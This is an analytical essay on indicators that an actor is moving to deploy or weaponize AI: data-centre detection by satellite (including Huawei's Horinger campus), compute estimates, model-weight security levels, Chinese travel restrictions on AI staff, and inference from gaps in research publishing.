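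Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The number comes from a single open analysis, in which an automated classifier recognised every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources.

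Above that limit, analysts can learn a surprising amount. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a four-step analysis of commercial satellite images of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

1. They compared the buildings. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey blocks, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye left that zone out.
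2. They measured the cooling. From the type, size and number of units on the four remaining blocks, they estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. The answer was 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of life. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured ghosts, which appear when the blades are turning. Three of the four blocks seemed to be running, with about 170 megawatts between them according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.
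4. They estimated the chips. Huawei's sales over time, with an assumed delay of four months between sale and use, suggested about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

The result for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the leading American site. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger would have only about 12 per cent of its capacity even at the top of the interval.

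None of these steps shows what the chips are computing. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's documents that its servers at the campus are suited to training and running large models, and they think the campus probably has a wide variety of users.

The method also depends on finding the site. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had switched on a 1-gigawatt data centre. That would be nearly six times the power in use at Horinger. But Cottier and Bye, who had searched broadly across China's main data-centre regions, thought only two sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's compute. Either much of the Z.ai site was still empty, the search missed it, or the source was wrong.

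Company records are also less helpful in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the country's biggest data-centre tenant does not file an American-style annual report and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. An American company's lease is much easier to check than a Chinese one, so finding fewer documents about a Chinese project does not mean the project is less serious.

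### Why a large reservation proves so little

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. A new $10 billion contract would once have been extraordinary, but it now adds only about 0.3 per cent to the total.

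So many actors with no hostile purpose build data centres that a new one is only weak evidence of plans for a weapon. The earlier example, which used invented percentages, assumed that 90 per cent of actors planning a weapon would build a data centre, as would 60 per cent of those with no such plans, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the boom raised the second figure to 85 per cent, the ratio would fall to about 1.06, and news of a data centre would raise the estimated probability that an actor is planning a weapon from 5 per cent to about 5.3 per cent.

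A state that wanted a modest amount of computing capacity for a weapon could also take it from existing commercial sites, which would not show in construction figures. One per cent of the stock of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, considerably more than Huawei appears to be running at Horinger. Much of this compute lies outside the companies that observers watch most closely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world total.

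Unusual commercial behaviour would be better evidence of a real move than a large purchase. An owner that keeps a finished site off the market while other firms are queuing for capacity is giving up income, which few businesses do willingly. This inference is untested, and a site can sit idle for innocent reasons. For example, the fourth block at Horinger seemed to be complete but idle in September 2026, and Cottier and Bye expected it to open by December.

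### Changes of purpose

Some changes in how an actor uses its chips would be much more informative than the number it owns. One is a shift from training models to running them (inference). A developer that moves most of its chips to inference has probably decided to put a model into use, so the shift is directly relevant to the deployment threshold.

Outsiders have little chance of seeing a developer shift compute from research to inference. Epoch AI notes in its definition of an AI data centre that the same site may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. Its researchers also estimate how much compute each developer uses for research and for inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that this differs from what the developer owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity and some technology groups rent theirs out. Training now involves running a model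 many times to produce practice answers, which makes it even harder to tell apart from inference. Even a confirmed shift to inference would not show whether the model was serving paying customers, the developer's own researchers or a military command.

The other change is a move to isolated government capacity, meaning chips on networks with no connection to the public internet, in buildings that only cleared staff may enter. Unlike the owner of an ordinary data centre, the owner of an isolated one cannot recover costs by renting spare capacity to commercial customers. Governments have peaceful reasons for isolation, such as protecting tax records or translating intercepted documents. Isolated capacity is therefore fairly good evidence that a government means to use AI for sensitive work, and weaker evidence that it means to cause harm with it. As a rough guess, its likelihood ratio for weaponization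 might be between 2 and 5, compared with barely more than 1 for a commercial site.

Government purchases of servers sometimes appear in procurement records, but capacity that a state borrows from a friendly company may leave no trace there, and satellite images do not show who a data centre's customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute without knowing who the customers are, and recommends requiring suppliers to identify them.

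### Work that needs few chips

All these methods are better at detecting large sites, but some important work does not need one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an investigation by Barnett (2025) into the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Around half took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. That is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but it fits in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

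However, Scher also cites practitioners who find that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly, and research showing that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. Researchers who want to know whether an idea works at the frontier need much more compute, which makes them easier to detect. The finding applies to research and does not mean that anyone can build a frontier model on one server.

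Frontier training may still need less compute than outsiders have assumed. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer.

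*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

A rough calculation shows what the number means for an observer. Suppose that each H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak. Then:

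training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

A facility with 10,000 H100s, at the limit of reliable satellite detection, could train a model using 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, but this would leave little capacity for the experiments that come first. The owner would also need Anthropic's level of skill, since a less efficient developer would use more operations to reach the same result. A site with Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days.

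An actor that has already built, downloaded or stolen a model needs no training run. A military unit that runs a finished model against a few foreign networks may need only a tiny fraction of the compute that a company needs to serve millions of customers. Because weaponization need not involve any new construction, it could be the least visible of the three thresholds.

A site becomes harder and more expensive to hide as it grows. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, and a site with 1,000 has cooling similar to that of a hotel or supermarket. Observers cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 if its owner is actively hiding it. Horinger's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a hidden site of 10,000 would cost roughly $800 million and one of 100,000 about $8 billion, before any spending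 on secrecy. Many organisations could afford the smaller site, but only states and the richest companies could afford the larger one.

### How compute does on the five tests

The verdict depends on whether the analyst is asking if the capacity is real or if it is part of a weapon.

| Test | Is the actor really building capacity? | Is it moving to weaponize AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a pretender | High from a binding contract upwards | Low, because the actor can earn the money back commercially |
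| Reversibility | Easy for letters, hard for buildings | Easy, because chips can change purpose where they stand |
| Innocent explanations | Few, once cooling and power are in place | Very many, with ordinary business the commonest |
| Visibility to outsiders | Good above about 10 megawatts, but poorer in China than in the United States | Very poor |
| Faking and hiding | A working site is hard to fake, and a small one is easy to hide | An actor can present commercial capacity as military, or hide military use inside a commercial site |

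Compute is useful for checking announcements but is a poor indicator of weaponization. If a minister promises an AI service for the whole of the armed forces and two years later there is no site, lease or rented capacity to run it, the promise was probably posturing or the project has run into trouble. The same lack of capacity would be weak evidence about a small cyber unit, which may need only a few racks of chips. Who has access to those chips and what they have orders to do with them matter more than the size of the country's data centres.

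## Hardened security and restrictions on staff

An actor with a model worth stealing has a reason to guard it, but guarding it well hampers its work. Researchers in a sealed building cannot try out an idea at home or discuss a problem with a friend at another company. Engineers have to wait for a second person to approve routine work, and some of the best staff leave for employers with fewer rules. These burdens recur daily, so strict security is mostly what Quek calls an installment cost, and an actor with nothing to protect should be unwilling to bear it for long.

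For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted experts on how AI developers could protect their research from spies. Experts who wanted the strongest measures and those who stressed the costs generally agreed that security was needed and that the costs were high. They disagreed about when the benefits justified the costs.

Strict security suggests that an actor has something worth stealing, or expects to have it soon. This is evidence about the capability threshold and only indirectly about weaponization, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 80 per cent of actors with a very valuable model harden their security, and 20 per cent of those without one do too. Hardening then has a likelihood ratio of 4 for whether the actor has such a model. Suppose also that every actor preparing an AI weapon has a valuable model, but so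 do 60 per cent of the others, because valuable models are also commercial products. Hardening would then appear in 80 per cent of the real moves to weaponize and in 56 per cent of the other cases (80 per cent of the 60, plus 20 per cent of the remaining 40). The likelihood ratio for weaponization is therefore only about 1.4, which would raise an estimate of 5 per cent to about 7.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

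The usual scale for measuring security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands |
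|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training, a cloud provider's ordinary protections |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, guards at data centres, outside reviews of security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, sweeps for unauthorised devices, two independent layers of security |
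| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

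An observer learns little when a developer reaches SL2, which is mostly good industry practice. SL3 is not much more informative, since it guards against criminals and disgruntled employees, whom any company with valuable trade secrets has reason to fear. The extra measures at SL4 make sense mainly against foreign intelligence services, and RAND expects them to reduce productivity and convenience much more. If security can help distinguish a real move to deploy or weaponize AI from experiment or posturing, it probably starts to do so at SL4.

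In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. That help might be a better indicator than the security itself, because a government is unlikely to lend its specialists to a private developer unless it values what the developer has. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at a written SL5 standard for AI data centres, and it aims partly to limit how much the security measures reduce productivity. If it succeeds in that, developers will sacrifice less by adopting SL5, so its adoption will be weaker evidence of a real move to deploy or weaponize AI.

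Outsiders can't judge a developer's security level with much confidence. Even RAND's experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail RAND's standard for SL2. So a lack of visible hardening is weak evidence that a developer has nothing worth stealing.

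### Which measures leave traces

Most protection of weights happens inside computers, where outsiders cannot see it, but protecting know-how involves restricting people, which is easier to notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stealing weights requires copying an enormous file, but an insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

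They propose five security levels for insights to match those for weights. At the fourth level, staff face strict rules on foreign travel, must report certain relationships, and may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. At the fifth, staff need security clearance or something like it, cannot do this work remotely, and may have to live on site.

Hardened security and restrictions on staff should leave several kinds of trace, though no one has tested how reliably. Vetting usually involves questions to referees and former colleagues, some of whom will talk. Isolated sites need planning permission, specialised builders and sometimes living quarters, which are unusual for a software company. When a team stops travelling, conference organisers and foreign collaborators notice. Job advertisements may be the easiest trace to collect, because an employer that suddenly wants engineers with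 security clearances or counter-intelligence staff has to recruit them.

Staff's freedom to travel is less informative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. Its researchers could then attend conferences while the model was protected by defences built to stop a foreign state.

### Anthropic's precaution

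Anthropic protects its models according to a series of AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, it had released every model under the second level, ASL-2. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which includes deployment measures that make it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and security measures that protect the model's weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers.

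Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another, which the company called preliminary, limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights take up so much space, a thief would have to copy them slowly or use enough bandwidth to raise an alarm.

Anthropic's announcement of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 did not confirm that the model had crossed the capability threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if it found that the model did not. It had ruled out the need for anything stricter. Its policy allows it to apply stronger protections than it is sure a model needs.

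The work also began before this model was ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started when its most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model did not need ASL-3, but the company expected that a later one might. Starting early gave Anthropic time to develop and test the safeguards before it had to rely on them.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted Anthropic's description of the release as "a precautionary and provisional action". The commenter was still slightly confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

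A developer can therefore harden security before confirming that a model has crossed the capability threshold, and a cautious one may do so for a model that never crosses it. In this case the measures accompanied a public release and gave no hint of weaponization. They are roughly at the level of RAND's SL3 and were aimed at similar outside attackers, but Anthropic still listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it needed to handle better.

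### China's exit rules and travel approvals

In 2026 China restricted the movement of AI specialists through a published regulation that applies to the whole population and an unpublished practice of requiring certain people to get approval before they go abroad. The two are easy to confuse.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the regulation on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. The official summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), covers travel warnings, visa paperwork and intermediaries, and does not mention technology. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), ministries may stop citizens from leaving if they have violated export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 6 allows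 the authorities not to notify the person concerned if notifying them could affect national security.

Legal readers differ about how far the article goes. Song and Guan, two lawyers writing for the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue that it applies only to people who have committed a violation, and that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. They see no new system of exit approval in it. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, takes a broader view. Its *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) treats the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export-control law.

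The translated wording favours Song and Guan's reading, although "or other regulations" could be read broadly. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says outsiders will know how China applies the rules only after there are cases. Because of Article 6, some of those cases may never become public.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to travel abroad. Employers have also asked top researchers to hand in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

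On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the travel restrictions had spread to relatives. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. The measure does not stop all of them from travelling, and it is unclear whether it covers the family of every restricted specialist.

The approvals do not seem to depend on the new regulation, since they began months before it and apply to people nobody has accused of a violation. Nearly all the coverage of the approvals goes back to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so an analyst should count it as roughly one report.

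### A secret machine that had not made a chip

The most detailed public account of secrecy around a strategic technology in China is about the machines that make advanced chips. These machines use extreme ultraviolet lithography to print the finest circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year.

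One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and his employers told him to call them by those names. No one outside was supposed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there.

Huawei, which coordinates much of China's wider effort to make its own chips, also has strict rules. Staff on its semiconductor teams often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the working week. Managers restrict phones on the more sensitive jobs and keep the teams apart so that few people know the scope of the whole effort.

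An analyst who learned of the aliases and the closed compound in 2024 would have been justified in concluding that China was making a serious attempt to build something important, but not that the machine was nearly ready. When Reuters published its account, the prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with the technology were not commercially available until 2019.

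Secrecy is much better evidence that an effort is serious than that it is close to use. A closed compound for an AI team could likewise contain a finished cyber weapon or a project with years of failure ahead of it. The lithography case is only an analogy for AI models, but probably a fair one here, because an organisation has to impose secrecy before it has a secret to lose.

The project also left traces. In March 2025 a state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. A team led by a former ASML scientist filed eight patents on light sources in 18 months. Auction sites listed old ASML equipment, and recruiters from Huawei had been approaching ASML's Chinese employees since at least 2020.

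Even so, the traces alone did not reveal the prototype. China had openly said it wanted to make its own chips, and all these activities fitted that goal. In April 2025, when the prototype was already complete, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Reuters learned about the machine from people who knew the project.

### Four explanations for the same restrictions

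A government that restricts its specialists may be protecting a breakthrough. It may also want to stop them from leaving, respond to foreign espionage, or tighten its control over society in general. Each motive should produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | China's exit rules and travel approvals | Lithography project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a breakthrough | Sudden limits on one team | Poor fit, because the limits cover many firms and some relatives | Fair fit, though the secrecy probably began before the prototype worked |
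| Stopping talent loss after the Manus sale | Limits on founders and senior staff who could leave or sell up | Good fit for the approvals, partial for the regulation | Poor fit, because the wider effort began years before the sale |
| Answering espionage | Limits on contacts, devices and access to information | Partial fit, since foreign services can approach people abroad | Good fit, with aliases and a closed compound |
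| General political control | Limits on many groups at once | Good fit for the regulation, partial for the approvals | Poor fit, because ordinary political control does not need false names |

Manus is a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots that the American company Meta agreed to buy for $2 billion. CISTEC cites reports that China barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country in March 2026. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the government blocked the sale in April. Bloomberg's sources connect the Manus case with China's limits on specialists' travel abroad. According to the summary in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), the deal increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent.

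The extension of the restrictions to families also suggests that they are meant to stop talent from leaving. An executive's child probably knows nothing about training a model, so restricting the child's travel protects few technical secrets directly, but it makes the executive more likely to come home. Fear of espionage could be part of the reason, because a foreign service might approach or threaten relatives, but preventing talent loss is the simpler explanation.

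Much of the regulation serves general control. Its 19 articles also deal with false visa applications, travel agents and citizens whom criminals lure into overseas scam centres. Asia Times adds that the rules should deter tourists from visiting "high-risk" countries such as Japan. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* notes that China already limited travel by nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and executives of state-owned companies. Similar limits now also apply to private firms, which suggests that officials consider AI work similarly strategic.

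The public record doesn't rule out a hidden breakthrough at one of these companies, but their reported use of Anthropic's Claude counts slightly against it. InternetUA also relays a report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another leading developer, on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude. Anthropic counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Companies that sent so much material to an American rival were not acting as if secrecy was their priority, although their government may guard their work more closely than they do.

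The lithography project had another reason for secrecy, whether or not it was making progress. It needed parts that Western export controls are meant to keep out of China, and Reuters' sources said networks of intermediaries sometimes hid the final buyer. Recruits also had reason to fear exposure, since ASML had won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer in 2019. A Chinese AI laboratory running on smuggled chips would have similar reasons for secrecy, even if its models were mediocre.

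### Faking, hiding and timing

A fence, a guardhouse and a few advertisements for cleared staff cost very little, and a developer can announce a high security level that outsiders have no way to check. It is harder to keep talented people working under strict rules for years. Staff who found that they were guarding nothing would complain or leave, and some would tell outsiders. Restrictions are therefore stronger evidence of a real move when they have lasted and the actor has visibly lost good people because of them.

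This argument is weaker for a state that can stop people from leaving, because most of the harm then falls on its specialists. The state still loses something in the long run. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the limits could have the opposite of their intended effect. Bloomberg's report raises the similar possibility that ambitious specialists will have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and moving abroad. Those losses would take years to appear, so they would do little to deter a government that wanted to posture now.

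Public restrictions are partly signals in Jervis's sense. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the exit rules "send a message" that China will act against leaks. Anthropic also had reason to publicise ASL-3, because it gains from a reputation for caution. The false names in Shenzhen are closer to an index, because the project tried to hide them from outsiders.

The isolation that protects a model from theft also hides its existence from analysts, and an organisation with a high level of security may deliberately spread false information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "canary traps" among their fourth-level measures, in which an organisation gives people slightly different versions of a document so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker. A foreign intelligence service that obtained one of these copies might be reading invented details.

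Some real moves would involve no extra security for model weights. RAND observes that once a developer has published a model's weights, securing particular copies has no value. A military unit that adapted a freely downloadable model for attacks on foreign networks would need to protect its target list, its methods and perhaps its modified version, but not the original model.

The timing of security measures is also hard for a warning analyst to interpret. Isolated buildings and clearance programmes can take years, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers who may need them to start before they are certain. An actor that follows this advice will tighten security early, perhaps for a capability it never develops. Other actors tighten security only after a theft or an embarrassing departure, so the change reveals little about what they will do next. A sudden, costly change that the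 actor tries to hide and that follows no obvious incident would be the most informative.

### Security measures on the five tests

| Test | Protection of weights | Restrictions on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a pretender | Low up to SL2, high at SL4 and SL5 | High for a company whose staff can resign, lower for a state that can stop them leaving |
| Reversibility | Easy for software controls, harder for isolated buildings | Easy, because an authority can hand back a passport in a day |
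| Innocent explanations | Trade secrets, customers' data, precaution | Talent loss, espionage, political control |
| Visibility to outsiders | Poor, apart from buildings and the developer's own statements | Fair, because staff, relatives and recruiters talk |
| Faking and hiding | Easy to claim and easy to hide | Hard to keep up as a show, and hard to hide once many people are involved |

Tighter security is better evidence of what an actor thinks it has than of what it intends to do. As a rough guess, a confirmed move from SL3 to SL4 might have a likelihood ratio of 3 to 5 as evidence that a developer has, or soon expects, a model that foreign states would try to steal. As evidence of weaponization, the ratio would be nearer 1.5. For travel approval requirements like China's, the ratio for weaponization is probably close to 1, since the most common explanations have nothing to do with weapons.

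A secret compound where AI researchers worked under false names would be much stronger evidence of a serious state programme, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 10 or more, because hardly any commercial laboratory would accept such conditions. An analyst would still have to find out whether the model worked and whether anyone outside the research team was learning to use it.

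## Research that stops appearing and models that are withheld

An organisation can also reveal secret work by what it stops publishing. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed a nuclear research programme. He had noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, and inferred that the United States had a secret project. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped to start the British bomb project, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1995 and confirmed that Flyorov was right.

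An AI analyst can look for two similar gaps: research that stops appearing, and a finished model that its developer does not release.

### What Flyorov inferred from missing papers

The inference depends on four conditions.

1. Physicists normally published their work. According to Physics Today (1976), even scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries traditionally found secrecy abhorrent.
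2. The papers stopped suddenly. A field that is running out of ideas would be more likely to fade over several years.
3. The authors were still at work. If they had merely lost interest in fission, they should have been publishing on something else.
4. They had no commercial reason to keep quiet. University physicists had no product to protect, so a military reason was the most likely one left.

The third condition was the shakiest. The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists were doing other war work, and the Americans might have done the same. The silence also extended beyond fission. A wartime note in TIME reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and said the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, now came out once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that wasn't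 secret. It also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, which was better evidence of a nuclear project than the general drop in published physics.

The missing papers did exist. APS News (2024) reports that the editors of the *Physical Review* held back studies relevant to the bomb and published them in 1946. They had good reason to worry about foreign readers. The historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* that two Soviet physicists had used a published paper by Peierls to help them calculate how much uranium a bomb would need, and arrived at 10 kilograms.

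Flyorov's letter may have had no effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* (another spelling of the name) says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Moscow already had stronger evidence, because in October 1941 a spy had supplied a British government committee's report that a bomb was feasible. Holloway believes officials did nothing with the report partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

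The lack of published papers could have helped answer Beria's doubts, because keeping a whole profession from publishing would have been much harder than forging a report. But it showed only that somebody was probably doing secret research, and the first bomb test was still more than three years away.

### How much AI companies still publish

Flyorov's method needs a habit of publishing, and some leading AI companies have only a weak one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits OpenAI with 64 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, and Anthropic with 62, after an adjustment for authorship. OpenAI's total comes to about one a month. If papers appear at random, the chance of a gap is:

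probability of no papers = e^(−expected number of papers)

If a tenth of OpenAI's papers concerned one topic, an observer would expect 0.6 of a paper on it in six months, and the probability of seeing none would be about 55 per cent. For a laboratory that normally published two papers a month on the topic, the probability would be about six in a million. Papers tend to cluster around conference deadlines, so chance gaps are more common than these figures suggest, but the significance of a gap still depends on how often the organisation normally publishes on the topic.

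John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, examined 317 private AI companies that had each reached a valuation above $1 billion. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight of them had led five or more papers or preprints. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because journals are slow. An analyst who watched only journals could therefore conclude that a company had become secretive when it had only started publishing in another format.

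*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then gradually fell. But the total number of papers rose tenfold over the decade, so companies did not necessarily publish fewer. The field as a whole became more open, as the share of experimental papers that shared both code and data rose from 11 to 64 per cent.

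Companies have also become less open about the models they sell. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as parameter counts or training data size for several of their largest systems. The average company's score on a transparency index reported by Stanford HAI (2026) rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall mostly returned the average to its 2023 level, but someone who had seen only the last two scores might have mistaken it for the start of a secret programme.

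Google DeepMind is a better subject for Flyorov's method because it built its reputation partly on publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Three former researchers said it was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. If DeepMind publishes nothing on one of these topics for six months, the embargo may now be the only reason.

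Fortune (2026) cites researchers at Zeki, which tracked departures from DeepMind, who think the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for scientists. A quarter of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, which also publishes little, so the rules cannot have been the only reason people left.

### Developers that stop publishing weights

A change is easier to notice when a developer regularly publishes its model weights. Alibaba had released the weights of many Qwen models, but in September 2025 it withheld those of Qwen3-Max, then its largest, and sold access through its cloud service. In July of that year, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, which had been the best-known American publisher of weights, would have to be careful about what it released openly as models became more powerful.

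Alibaba sells access to its models, which could explain why it withholds weights, because customers have less reason to pay for a model they can download. A developer that stopped publishing its weights and sold nothing in their place would be harder to explain. If several developers in one country did so in the same month, a government order would be a serious possibility, though either a new safety rule or a military programme could produce that pattern.

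### Why competition explains most of the silence

Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points out in 许's article that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company usually gains little by disclosing technical advances. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is the standard cautionary example. Google patented parts of the design, but another researcher quoted in the article says nobody paid Google for it.

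An example with invented figures shows how much this weakens Flyorov's inference. Suppose that 90 per cent of teams that begin secret military work stop publishing on a topic. If only 5 per cent of other teams stopped, as might have been true of physicists before the war, the likelihood ratio would be 18, and silence would raise the estimated probability that a team had begun such work from 5 per cent to about 49 per cent. If 60 per cent of other teams stopped for commercial reasons, the ratio would be 1.5, and the estimate would rise from 5 per cent to only about 7 per cent.

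| Flyorov's condition | American nuclear physics in 1942 | Leading AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Established habit of publishing | Strong | Weak at OpenAI and Anthropic, stronger at Google DeepMind |
| Sudden silence | Yes, but wartime censorship also covered other fields | No, a gradual decline over several years |
| Same authors still at work | Probable, but hard to check from Moscow | Often possible to check |
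| No commercial reason | Yes | No |

A gap in a company's publications is more informative if it starts suddenly and affects only one topic or team while the rest of the company publishes as before. Competition usually leads a company to withhold research related to what it hopes to sell, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden gap in a field with no obvious customers.

Even when papers stop appearing in only one field, the reason may be innocent. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times found in July 2026 that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work within the past year. AlphaFold is DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Protein research has possible uses in biological weapons, so an observer who saw the team's papers stop appearing could have drawn an alarming conclusion.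 The Financial Times described the moves as part of an overhaul of Google's research strategy.

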